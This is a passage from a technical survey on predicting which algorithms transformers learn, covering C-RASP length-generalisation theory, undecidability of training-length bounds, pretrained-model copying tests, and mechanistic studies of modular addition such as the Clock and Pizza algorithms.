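The researchers call their conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts behaviour. They don't claim that a trained network's weights resemble a compiled RASP-L program, although they found some evidence that the counting networks do follow the program above. They also can't say how far a network will generalise or how diverse the data must be. Predicting either would require finding the shortest program that fits the data, which is probably infeasible. RASP-L also has no complete formal definition, so people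 can fail to find a program for a task but can't prove that none exists.

### Counting programs and an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) closed that gap with C-RASP, a small counting language that Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced earlier the same year. At each position i of a string, a C-RASP program computes truth values and whole numbers. It can test which letter is at i, combine truth values with "and" and "not", and count the positions up to i where some statement is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. The program's answer is the truth value that its last step computes at the end of the string.

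MAJORITY, the rule "more *a*'s than *b*'s", takes three lines:

A(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold *a*

B(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold *b*

Answer(i) = [B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i)]

On *abaab*, A ends at 3 and B at 2, so the last line compares 3 with 3 and the answer is "yes". The same three lines work for strings of any length.

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute PARITY, here the rule "an even number of *a*'s", for strings of every length. A program could test whether A is 0, 2 or 4, and so on, but it can contain only finitely many such tests, so this approach fails once the string is long enough. The result also holds for an extended version of C-RASP, which can also test whether a position number is even, for example, or whether one position comes just before another.

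| Rule | Does a C-RASP program exist? |
|---|---|
| The string has more *a*'s than *b*'s | Yes |
| The string starts with *a* | Yes |
| The brackets balance | Yes |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes, in the extended version |
| The number of *a*'s is even | No |
| The last letter other than *e* is *b* | No |
| Copy any string | No |

The list doesn't follow ordinary ideas of difficulty. A two-state machine can keep track of the last letter other than *e*, but the number of times each letter occurred doesn't determine which came last.

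The main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers that can read up to n tokens and that match the target on every input of length n/2 or less, and it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends only on position and links distant positions. If the target has a C-RASP program, then for every n above some N₀, any transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n.

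The proof works by elimination. Because one program solves the task at every length, the scores of the chosen transformers stay below a fixed limit, and transformers below that limit can implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length. Eventually only correct algorithms remain.

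Real training, by contrast, uses a sample of the short inputs, ends up wherever gradient descent takes it, and doesn't minimise this score. The theorem doesn't give the value of N₀ or prove that a transformer must fail on targets without a program when the test inputs are twice as long as the training ones.

The evidence for failure therefore comes mainly from experiments. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 languages (sets of strings) from a 2020 benchmark on which transformers had given puzzlingly mixed results. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Among the 17 languages, the transformers generalised on exactly the 13 that have programs.

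However, C-RASP doesn't solve the original puzzle about six labelled strings. "Starts with *a*" and "more *a*'s than *b*'s" both have programs, so the theorem implies that the idealised learner would eventually learn either one. It doesn't predict which rule a transformer would learn when the examples fit both. The idealised learner is never in that situation, because it is given the answer for every short string.

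### Two languages that look alike

Before 2026, deciding whether a rule had a C-RASP program took a new proof for each rule. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, solved the problem for all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. They proved that a regular language has a program in C-RASP without the positional tests exactly when it can be built, by a particular kind of composition, from languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting.

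They also give an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether such a program exists. It tries to reconstruct the language's machine from layers of counters, at each step looking for a counter that stays within bounds and adds new information. A program exists exactly when the algorithm can complete the reconstruction before running out of useful counters. The running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the machine's state, which can be far larger than the number of states.

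The leading example compares (*ab* + *bbaa*)\* with (*ab* + *aabb*)\*. Strings in the first language consist of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* in any order, and strings in the second use *ab* and *aabb* instead. A program has to determine its position within a block. Let h be the number of *a*'s so far minus the number of *b*'s.

In (*ab* + *bbaa*)\*, h is −1 both after the first *b* of a long block and after *bba*, but the next letter must be *b* in the first case and *a* in the second. Counting can distinguish the two cases by subtracting the number of *a*'s that brought h to 0 from the number of *b*'s that brought h to −2. Each completed long block adds one to both counts and short blocks add nothing to either, so the difference is 0 after the first *b* and 1 after *bba*.

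In (*ab* + *aabb*)\*, h is 1 both after the first *a* of a block and after *aab*. The corresponding method, which would subtract the number of *b*'s that brought h to 0 from the number of *a*'s that brought h to 2, fails because short blocks also end with a *b* that brings h to 0. The difference therefore changes with every short block and no longer shows where in a block the program is. The algorithm rules out every other counting method too. In line with this, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on strings of up to 150 extended (*ab* + *bbaa*)\* but not (*ab* + *aabb*)\*.

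Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 125 regular languages, most of them generated automatically, with test strings of up to 500 letters. The networks had to output the machine's state after each letter. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training length for languages with a C-RASP program, but fell quickly for the others, usually soon after length 50. Yang and colleagues report no exceptions. The pattern was the same with ten times as much training data, and for 50 more complicated languages with training strings of up to 200 letters.

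For each language, the researchers tried at least 54 combinations of network size and learning rate. Among those with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, they kept the one that did best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five runs with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, and their main graphs show the best of the five. Showing the best run makes the failures more convincing, but it makes the successes weaker evidence about a typical run. Averages over the five runs still show the same division between successes and failures.

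The results also depend on the set-up. The researchers removed all positional information and put a separator after each letter, where the network gave its answer. Without the separator, the network could follow a rule such as "the last letter is *b*" just by reading the current letter. In 2025, Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell had concluded, more pessimistically, that transformers consistently fail outside a smaller class of languages. They tested only three languages that C-RASP can express but the smaller class excludes, and they trained networks to classify whole strings rather than to track states. If that difference in objective explains the disagreement, C-RASP leaves out a relevant factor, because it doesn't account for the objective.

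The difference between counting and remembering what came last also affects more practical tasks, such as checking plans. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a plan that adds coloured balls to a bag and removes them. If the plan may add a colour only when it is absent and remove it only when it is present, the two actions alternate, so counting them is enough to tell whether the colour is in the bag. If the plan may also add a colour that is already there, counting fails because only the last action on that colour matters. They proved that transformers can learn to check alternating plans longer than those in training, assuming an idealised learner like the one above, and their experimental results on several planning problems were consistent with this.

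Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit only in some formats. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that if a transformer writes these steps with a fixed set of symbols, the guarantee covers only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Transformers that answer directly can't go beyond TC⁰ either. The guarantee extends to any computation if the supply of symbols grows with the problem, so that each memory location has its own label, and if the steps record each change of value instead of the value alone. These format changes improved length generalisation in experiments on parity, logical formulas and permutations. The format of the training data can therefore help determine which algorithm a transformer learns.

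### How long the training strings must be

Knowing the length N₀ in the theorem of Huang and colleagues would show when the training strings are long enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, March 2026) proves that no general method can calculate a safe value. Suppose someone knows only that the target has a C-RASP program of size c or less. Two such programs can agree on every short string and still differ on a long one. Let f(c) be the shortest length by which any two programs that compute different rules have disagreed at least once. Complete data up to length f(c) would identify the target.

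For every c, f(c) is finite, because there are only finitely many programs of size c. But no algorithm can compute f(c), or any upper bound on it, for every c. This is true even for programs of depth two, in which one count can depend on a comparison between other counts.

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that there is no such method. A C-RASP program can check a proposed solution if the number of *x*'s in a string stands for the value of x, and so on. To check x + y = z, it compares the number of *z*'s with the number of *x*'s and *y*'s together. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string has two *x*'s followed by three blocks, each with one *y* and two *z*'s, and the program checks that every block has as many *z*'s as there are *x*'s. (The actual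 construction adds some marker letters.)

Combining such checks turns any polynomial equation into a program that answers "yes" to some string if and only if the equation has a solution. If f(c) had a computable upper limit, one could try every string up to that length. Finding no "yes" would prove that the program is equivalent to one that always answers "no", and so that the equation has no solution. This procedure would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible.

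The theorem rules out a general formula that takes the size of the target program and returns a training length guaranteed to be enough. More realistic assumptions about training wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner has complete data and fits it perfectly. The theorem doesn't rule out formulas for narrower families of programs, and earlier work had found some. For one-layer programs such as MAJORITY, a length proportional to the square of the largest constant in the program is enough. The theorem also doesn't conflict with the algorithm for regular languages, which determines whether a program exists, not how much data is needed to find it. A network may well learn the right rule from short strings, even though nobody could have guaranteed it from their length. The theorem is separate from computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes can't be predicted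 faster than by running them.

The result also assumes that the transformer doesn't round numbers inside attention, but real computers store every number with a fixed number of bits. Yang and colleagues show that if attention rounds too, a training length exponential in the size of the program is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. For example, the rule "at least 2²⁰ *a*'s" has a short description, but it agrees with "always no" on every string of fewer than about a million letters. The bound on training length can be calculated, but it applies to fewer rules. A transformer with rounded attention can count only up to some limit, so it can't compute MAJORITY for strings of every length.

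### Whether pretraining removes the limits

Most of these experiments train small networks from random weights on a single task. Language models are pretrained on vast amounts of text, which could give them abilities that a small network never acquires. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this with retrieval and copying. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to return the letter just before or just after a given letter. In theory, it makes no difference which of the two the model has to return. If the given letter appears several times, a C-RASP program exists for finding its first occurrence but not its last. For copying, a program exists only if no token repeats.

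The researchers used strings of 10 to 50 characters to prompt versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The theory predicted the results poorly. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, although no program exists for this, and often failed to find the letter after a first occurrence, which a program can do. They were also consistently better at retrieving to the right than to the left.

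C-RASP is about inputs longer than those in training, though, and 50 characters is short compared with the texts these models learned from. On meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, the models made copying errors. Nearly all these errors began at a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph, followed by different tokens, which is where the theory suggests copying should fail.

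To control the training length, Veitsman and colleagues further trained a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. This time the theory's predictions were right on all ten tasks. The model was perfect on the six that have a C-RASP program and got worse on the other four. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

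The program for copying a string without repeats uses an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. When the researchers disabled these heads in the further-trained model, its accuracy at forward copying fell to zero. Disabling the heads that copy the token before the earlier occurrence had no effect on forward copying but ruined backward copying. Here the theory came close to predicting a circuit as well as behaviour, although induction heads were already well known.

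This is good evidence that pretraining doesn't automatically remove the limits, but it comes from one fairly small model. The researchers leave open whether the limits matter for models trained on very long inputs.

### Rival predictors

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a task's globality to predict whether a transformer can learn it. Globality is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token appears, give some useful information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if globality stays constant as inputs get longer.

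In their main example, the network is given a list of connections that form either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points, and it has to decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps. For a variant with three rings, they proved that a form of gradient descent fails.

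The globality conjecture and C-RASP lead to different predictions about PARITY, the task of deciding whether the number of *a*'s is even. The letter counts alone determine the answer, so the task has the lowest possible globality and the conjecture predicts that transformers can learn it. C-RASP predicts that they won't extend the rule to longer inputs. Both predictions could be right, because globality concerns learning at a given length. But Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which transformers couldn't even fit the training data for parity beyond a certain length, which is some evidence against the globality conjecture.

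Algorithmic alignment, which Keyulu Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019, predicts how many examples a network will need. A network aligns well with an algorithm if each of its parts has to learn only one simple step. For example, a standard shortest-path algorithm repeatedly updates each point's distance using its neighbours' distances. A graph network also combines information from neighbours repeatedly, so it needs to learn only the update, while an ordinary feedforward network has to learn the whole loop. RASP-L applies a similar idea to transformers. However, the alignment theorem assumes that each part trains on its own step. The ring task is hard because training doesn't supply these steps, even though a deep enough transformer could follow the connections one by one.

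Minimum-degree interpolation, which Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses data that fit more than one rule. It predicts that the network will learn the rule that can be written as the polynomial of lowest degree. Zhou and colleagues built a case in which this prediction differs from the one based on the shortest RASP-L program. The inputs had 20 bits, and the correct answer was 1 only if every bit was 1. In training, at most one bit was 0, and it was always among the first 15. The degree-one polynomial x₁ + … + x₁₅ − 14 fits these data perfectly and ignores the last five bits. The shortest RASP-L program searches the whole input for a 0, because ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer.

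The researchers then tested a transformer on inputs with a 0 among the last five bits, which were absent from its training data. It answered correctly every time, as RASP-L predicts and the polynomial does not. This is only one example, and they designed it to separate the two theories, but the correct prediction came from the architecture. They report that ordinary feedforward networks trained on the same data don't behave this way.

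## Modular addition: a learned algorithm taken apart

Researchers have to look inside a network to distinguish two programs that always give the same answers, and modular addition has become a standard task for doing so. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because counting starts again after 12. In the task, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Many experiments use p = 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Nothing in the input shows that the symbols stand for numbers or that 8 comes after 7.

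### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on part of such a table soon answered every training question correctly but failed on the held-out ones. After much longer training, their accuracy on the held-out questions rose abruptly. This late jump in generalisation is called grokking.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the change in a small network with p = 23, trained on three quarters of the 529 sums. Once the network had memorised these, its test accuracy was already about 70% because of a shortcut. The network adds the vectors for the two inputs before doing anything else, so it treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 identically. It answered a held-out sum correctly if the training set contained the same sum in the other order, and got the rest wrong.

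The later improvement depends on weight decay, a part of the learning rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. By the end of memorisation, each neuron's weights contain one strong wave-like pattern, mixed with weaker patterns that help fit the particular training examples. Further training strengthens the main pattern while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss falls sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay acts almost alone, and accuracy rises slowly towards 100%. The general solution therefore starts to form during memorisation, well before it shows in the test results.

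The amount of weight decay can determine which kind of solution a network reaches. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks on 80% of the sums for p = 113, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random numbers. They changed only the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Random training answers | Held-out sums |
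|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Learned | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Learned | Nearly 100% |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | High accuracy |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

With the architecture and data fixed, the amount of weight decay determines whether a network only memorises, follows the rule, or follows the rule and also stores the exceptions. Wang and colleagues have a theory of why weight decay acts as a threshold, but they found the specific values by experiment.

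### The Clock algorithm

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights of a one-layer transformer how it computed these sums after grokking. Their algorithm, which others later named Clock, treats numbers as angles. For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, it has three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°.
2. Add the angles, which gives 420°, the same direction as 60°.
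3. Find the number at 60°, which is 2.

The network stores coordinates instead of angles. It represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, k = 1 puts them 30° apart in the usual order, and k = 5 puts them 150° apart. Adding two angles from their coordinates requires a formula from trigonometry:

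cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

For 8 and 6, this gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar formula gives the sine. Both formulas multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, which is awkward for a network that mostly adds numbers and sets negative values to zero. Attention makes the multiplication easier because a head multiplies information from a position by an attention weight, which can depend on a different input.

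Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, for the correct answer. With p = 59, a neighbouring number on the circle scores 0.99, so one frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks used between three and eight frequencies and added up the scores.

### The Pizza algorithm

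Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks reliably find this algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59. One was standard. The other had constant attention, meaning that its heads gave every position the same weight whatever the input, so attention could no longer multiply anything. The second kind also learned to add perfectly, and it also placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them in another way:

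1. Place each number on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. For 8 and 6, it lies in the direction 210°.
3. Double that angle, which gives 420°, or 60°, and find the number there, which is 2.

The midpoint's direction is halfway between the two angles, so doubling it gives their sum. For 11 and 3, whose sum is also 2, the midpoint lies at 30°, opposite 210°, and doubling that also gives 60°. The midpoints for any one answer lie on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

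Taking a midpoint needs only addition, and a feedforward layer can do the doubling. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a network can build an absolute value from two ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained networks actually do it. Each neuron responds most to midpoints in one direction and raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. The neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral over all directions φ:

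∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is the Clock score, apart from the factor of ⅔. Yip and colleagues used this description to prove limits on the layer's error without running the layer on every input. They also confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

Pizza's weakness is that its score depends on the length of the midpoint vector, which the integral leaves out. The numbers 1 and 7 lie at 30° and 210°, directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish the three pairs, although their sums are 8, 10 and 0. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, and zero for 1 and 7.

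With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the score for nearly opposite pairs is close to zero. Pairs that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not nearly opposite at another, so networks combine several circles. Yip and colleagues also found weaker circles at twice each main frequency, where these pairs are close together.

### Which networks learn which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues tested which algorithm each of their two networks used by removing all but one circle from its embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as expected of a network using the Pizza algorithm. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's output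 scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. These results are stronger evidence of which algorithm a network uses than circles in its embeddings, because both algorithms use circles.

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. Pizza uses only the sum of the vectors, so the responses are the same. In Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the standard one 33.36%.
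- Distance irrelevance shows whether the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It is the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value indicates Pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

They then varied the architecture continuously between the two kinds with a setting α, called the attention rate. Each head's attention weights were α times the learned weights plus (1 − α) times a constant. The network is a standard transformer at α = 1 and has constant attention at α = 0.

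Networks with circular embeddings mostly learned Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp change in between. The attention rate at which this change happened rose almost linearly as the researchers widened the network from 32 to 512. They suggest that extra width makes the feedforward layer more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use Clock for some circles and Pizza for others.

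This map of algorithmic phases comes close to what a forecaster would want. If the data and objective stay the same, it can be used to predict which of two algorithms a new one-layer network will probably learn, given the network's attention rate and width. One could have guessed the direction of the effect, since constant attention removes the easy way to multiply, but the position of the boundary came from the training runs.

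The map also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves and could still reach perfect accuracy on held-out sums. Zhong and colleagues did not work out those networks' algorithms. Their test for circles requires the main directions of the embedding to match pure waves almost exactly, so some of the rejected networks may use approximate circles. Even so, using the map requires knowing first that a network will form circles.

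### One algorithm or several?

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set whose members combine in pairs according to a few rules, such as the rotations of a wheel or the ways to shuffle a deck of cards. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks compute all group operations in the same way. The network turns each member of the group into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the member whose matrix matches the product. Clock is the case in which the matrices are rotations. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group. If the proposal is right, knowing a group's representations would narrow down in advance what a network could learn.

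In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined the same kind of network, trained under the same conditions on permutations, or shuffles, and found circuits based on cosets instead. One coset consists of all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle does that and the second moves the third card to fifth place, the two together move the top card to fifth place. This fact narrows the answer to one coset, and a few such facts identify the answer completely. Different training can't explain the disagreement between the two groups of researchers, which is about how to interpret the trained weights.

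McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one coset algorithm. They base their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that each number from 0 to 90 has a unique pair of remainders on division by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. To add modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, one can therefore add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combine the results.

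A prime such as 59 has no factors to use, but a network can group numbers in a similar way by placing them on a circle. One of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had frequency 17. Adding 7 to a number moves it 7 × 17 = 119 places around this circle of 59, or two full turns plus one place. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and 24 are therefore consecutive on the circle, and a neuron that responds strongly to 10 also responds to the others, but less strongly the further they are from 10 on the circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

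The same network's other main circles had frequencies 3 and 44. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and each circle contributes an ideal cosine score. On the frequency-17 circle alone, the wrong answer 17 scores 0.99, and the correct answer scores 1. When the scores from all three circles are added, the answer 17 scores 0.56, the correct answer scores 3, and no wrong answer scores above 1.94.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies for p = 59, or eight for p = 5,900, are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in trained standard transformers, constant-attention transformers and plain feedforward networks. In most of the networks they tested,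 the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave.

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever p had suitable factors. For p = 66, networks did prefer frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that had no exact cosets. The researchers saw no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency, which led them to the approximate version. They conjecture that it applies to every group, but the evidence covers only modular addition and, from Stander and colleagues, permutations.

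Whether networks learn one algorithm or several depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Level of description | Example for p = 59 | Does it vary between networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The remainder of a + b | No |
| Abstract algorithm | Narrow down the answer at several frequencies and combine the results | No, in the networks McCracken and colleagues studied |
| Concrete algorithm | Multiply coordinates (Clock), or take a midpoint and double its angle (Pizza) | Yes, with attention rate and width |
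| Frequencies | 3, 17 and 44 | Yes, with the random starting weights |

The abstract algorithm is easier to predict than the concrete one because it is compatible with more networks. It still rules out a stored table of answers and gives a rough idea of how many frequencies to expect. But we need the concrete algorithm to predict that a Pizza network will be least confident on pairs of nearly opposite inputs. A forecast of Clock is therefore more likely to be wrong than a forecast of approximate cosets, although both could be right about the same network.

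The wave-based description also fits networks trained in other settings. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sums whose inputs could be variables, such as b + 19 after b = 17. The form they expected the neurons to take, based on earlier work, matched the trained network almost perfectly. The same feedforward layer did the addition whether the numbers were given directly or through variables. They analysed only one training run in detail. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, also changed the objective, training a network to turn random noise into a picture of the answer, with letters standing for the numbers. This network also showed grokking, and it combined waves at four main frequencies using the trigonometric formulas behind Clock. In both cases,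 earlier analyses of simpler networks had shown the researchers what to look for.

### Deriving the waves from the training set-up

Several groups have tried to derive the waves from the architecture, data and objective. All of them published after Nanda and colleagues had found the algorithm in trained weights, so they were explaining an outcome they already knew. The strength of each explanation depends on how much it assumes.

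Later in 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues studied the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the scores of wrong answers. They proved that in the network with the largest margin for a given size of weights, each neuron uses a single frequency and the neurons together use all of them (29 for p = 59). The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, uses an unusual measure of weight size, and does not show whether training reaches this network. He and colleagues partly addressed this last question by showing that, while the weights are small, reducing the usual loss is almost the same as increasing the average margin.

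The result fits the simplest feedforward networks, which use all the frequencies, but not transformers, which use only a few. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding to a feedforward network sharply reduced the number of frequencies it used, but they did not know why.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derive the path of training as well as its end point. Their theory covers two-layer networks with tiny starting weights. At first, no neuron has a noticeable effect on the output, and each neuron's weights change direction much faster than they grow. They turn towards whatever maximises the utility

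U = average over the data of (the neuron's output × the remaining error),

so the neuron comes to match the part of the task that the network still gets wrong. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to matter, and the loss drops. The active neurons then adjust together, which changes the remaining error, and the process repeats.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encode 0 as a fixed pattern of p values and every other number a as the same pattern shifted by a places. They prove that a pure wave at the pattern's strongest frequency maximises the utility, and that there are no other local maxima where a neuron could get stuck. Once the network has learned that frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the network learns the next strongest. In one test with p = 20, the pattern combined waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network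 learned them in that order. The minimum wait before the network learns a frequency grows with the inverse cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes the wait about eight times as long, other things being equal.

This derivation assumes that neurons square their input, that the loss is squared error, that training covers every possible sum, and that all the neurons for one frequency switch on together. It does not assume waves in the weights. Nobody has proved in general that the two-step process matches ordinary training, although simulations of the two agree closely. In the usual encoding, where each number is a single 1 among zeros, every frequency is equally strong, so the theory does not predict the order in which the network learns them, and something else must determine it.

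### How starting weights select a frequency

He and colleagues traced the choice to the random starting weights. Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves, so before training each neuron contains a random mixture of every frequency. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the neuron's input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the angle by which the output wave is out of step with its ideal position, which is at twice the input wave's angle. Early in training,

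dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while D moves towards zero. A frequency with D = 0 starts growing twice as fast as an equally large one with D = 60°, and one with D above 90° shrinks at first. Larger waves also grow faster, so a small early lead soon becomes overwhelming. He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest D very probably ends up dominating. In simulations with random sizes, a larger starting wave helped too.

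This rule uses only information available before training. Anyone with the random seed can break each neuron's starting weights into waves and identify the frequency the neuron will probably learn. But the rule predicts less about the network as a whole. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and all of them appeared among the experiment's 512 neurons. The rule doesn't identify which few frequencies a transformer will keep. The proof again assumes tiny starting weights and neurons that square their input, although the experiments with ReLU show much the same pattern.

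When all the frequencies are present and evenly balanced, the theory also predicts false peaks in the scores at twice each input. For 5 + 9 with p = 23, the scores peak at the correct answer, 14, with false peaks about half as high at 10 and 18. These false peaks come from the same dependence on a − b that weakens Pizza. Training makes the gap between the peaks large enough for the network to answer correctly.

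Wang and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the weights should be broken up into waves. They start instead from statistics of the training data, such as how often each second input and answer occur together for a given first input. For modular addition, these statistics form matrices that shift a list of numbers by a fixed number of places. Waves are the only patterns that all such shifts leave unchanged apart from a constant factor, so the equations for early training separate into one independent set for each frequency. The argument holds only for small starting weights and an activation function that curves at zero. Tanh does not curve there, and networks with tanh generalised poorly in their experiments.

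They tested the simplified equations on a network with p = 7 and 50 neurons, using the same starting weights as in real training. About half the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these. Only three frequencies are possible when p = 7, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues also applied the approach to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 XOR 3 is 6, because 101 and 011 differ in their first two digits, which gives 110. From the data alone, they derived that the neurons should use Hadamard patterns, which are particular lists of +1s and −1s, instead of waves. When they trained a network on XOR for numbers from 0 to 63, neurons with these patterns appeared and grew. Mathematicians already knew that Hadamard patterns play the same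 role for XOR as waves do for modular addition, but the derivation didn't require taking apart a network trained on XOR first.

None of these derivations includes learned attention, so they don't explain why Clock replaces Pizza as the attention rate rises. Researchers still have only an empirical boundary, which Zhong and colleagues measured by training networks on both sides of it.

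## Experiments that vary the training data

Zhong and colleagues found their boundary between Clock and Pizza by changing the architecture and keeping the data fixed. Other researchers do the reverse, changing the data in small steps to find where the learned algorithm changes. Many of their experiments concern in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a language model can continue a pattern after seeing a few translated sentences.

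### Familiar urns and new ones

Suppose each training sequence lists the colours of balls drawn with replacement from one of D urns, and a network has to predict the next colour. Nothing in the sequence identifies the urn. Each urn is a task, and D is the task diversity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares trained transformers with two ideal ways of making this prediction.

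The memorising predictor knows the contents of all D urns. It works out how probable each urn is, given the balls so far, and averages the urns' contents using those probabilities. The generalising predictor knows nothing about the particular urns and assumes that every mixture of colours was equally likely beforehand. After n balls, of which n_k had colour k, it gives that colour a probability of

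(n_k + 1) / (n + m),

where m is the number of colours.

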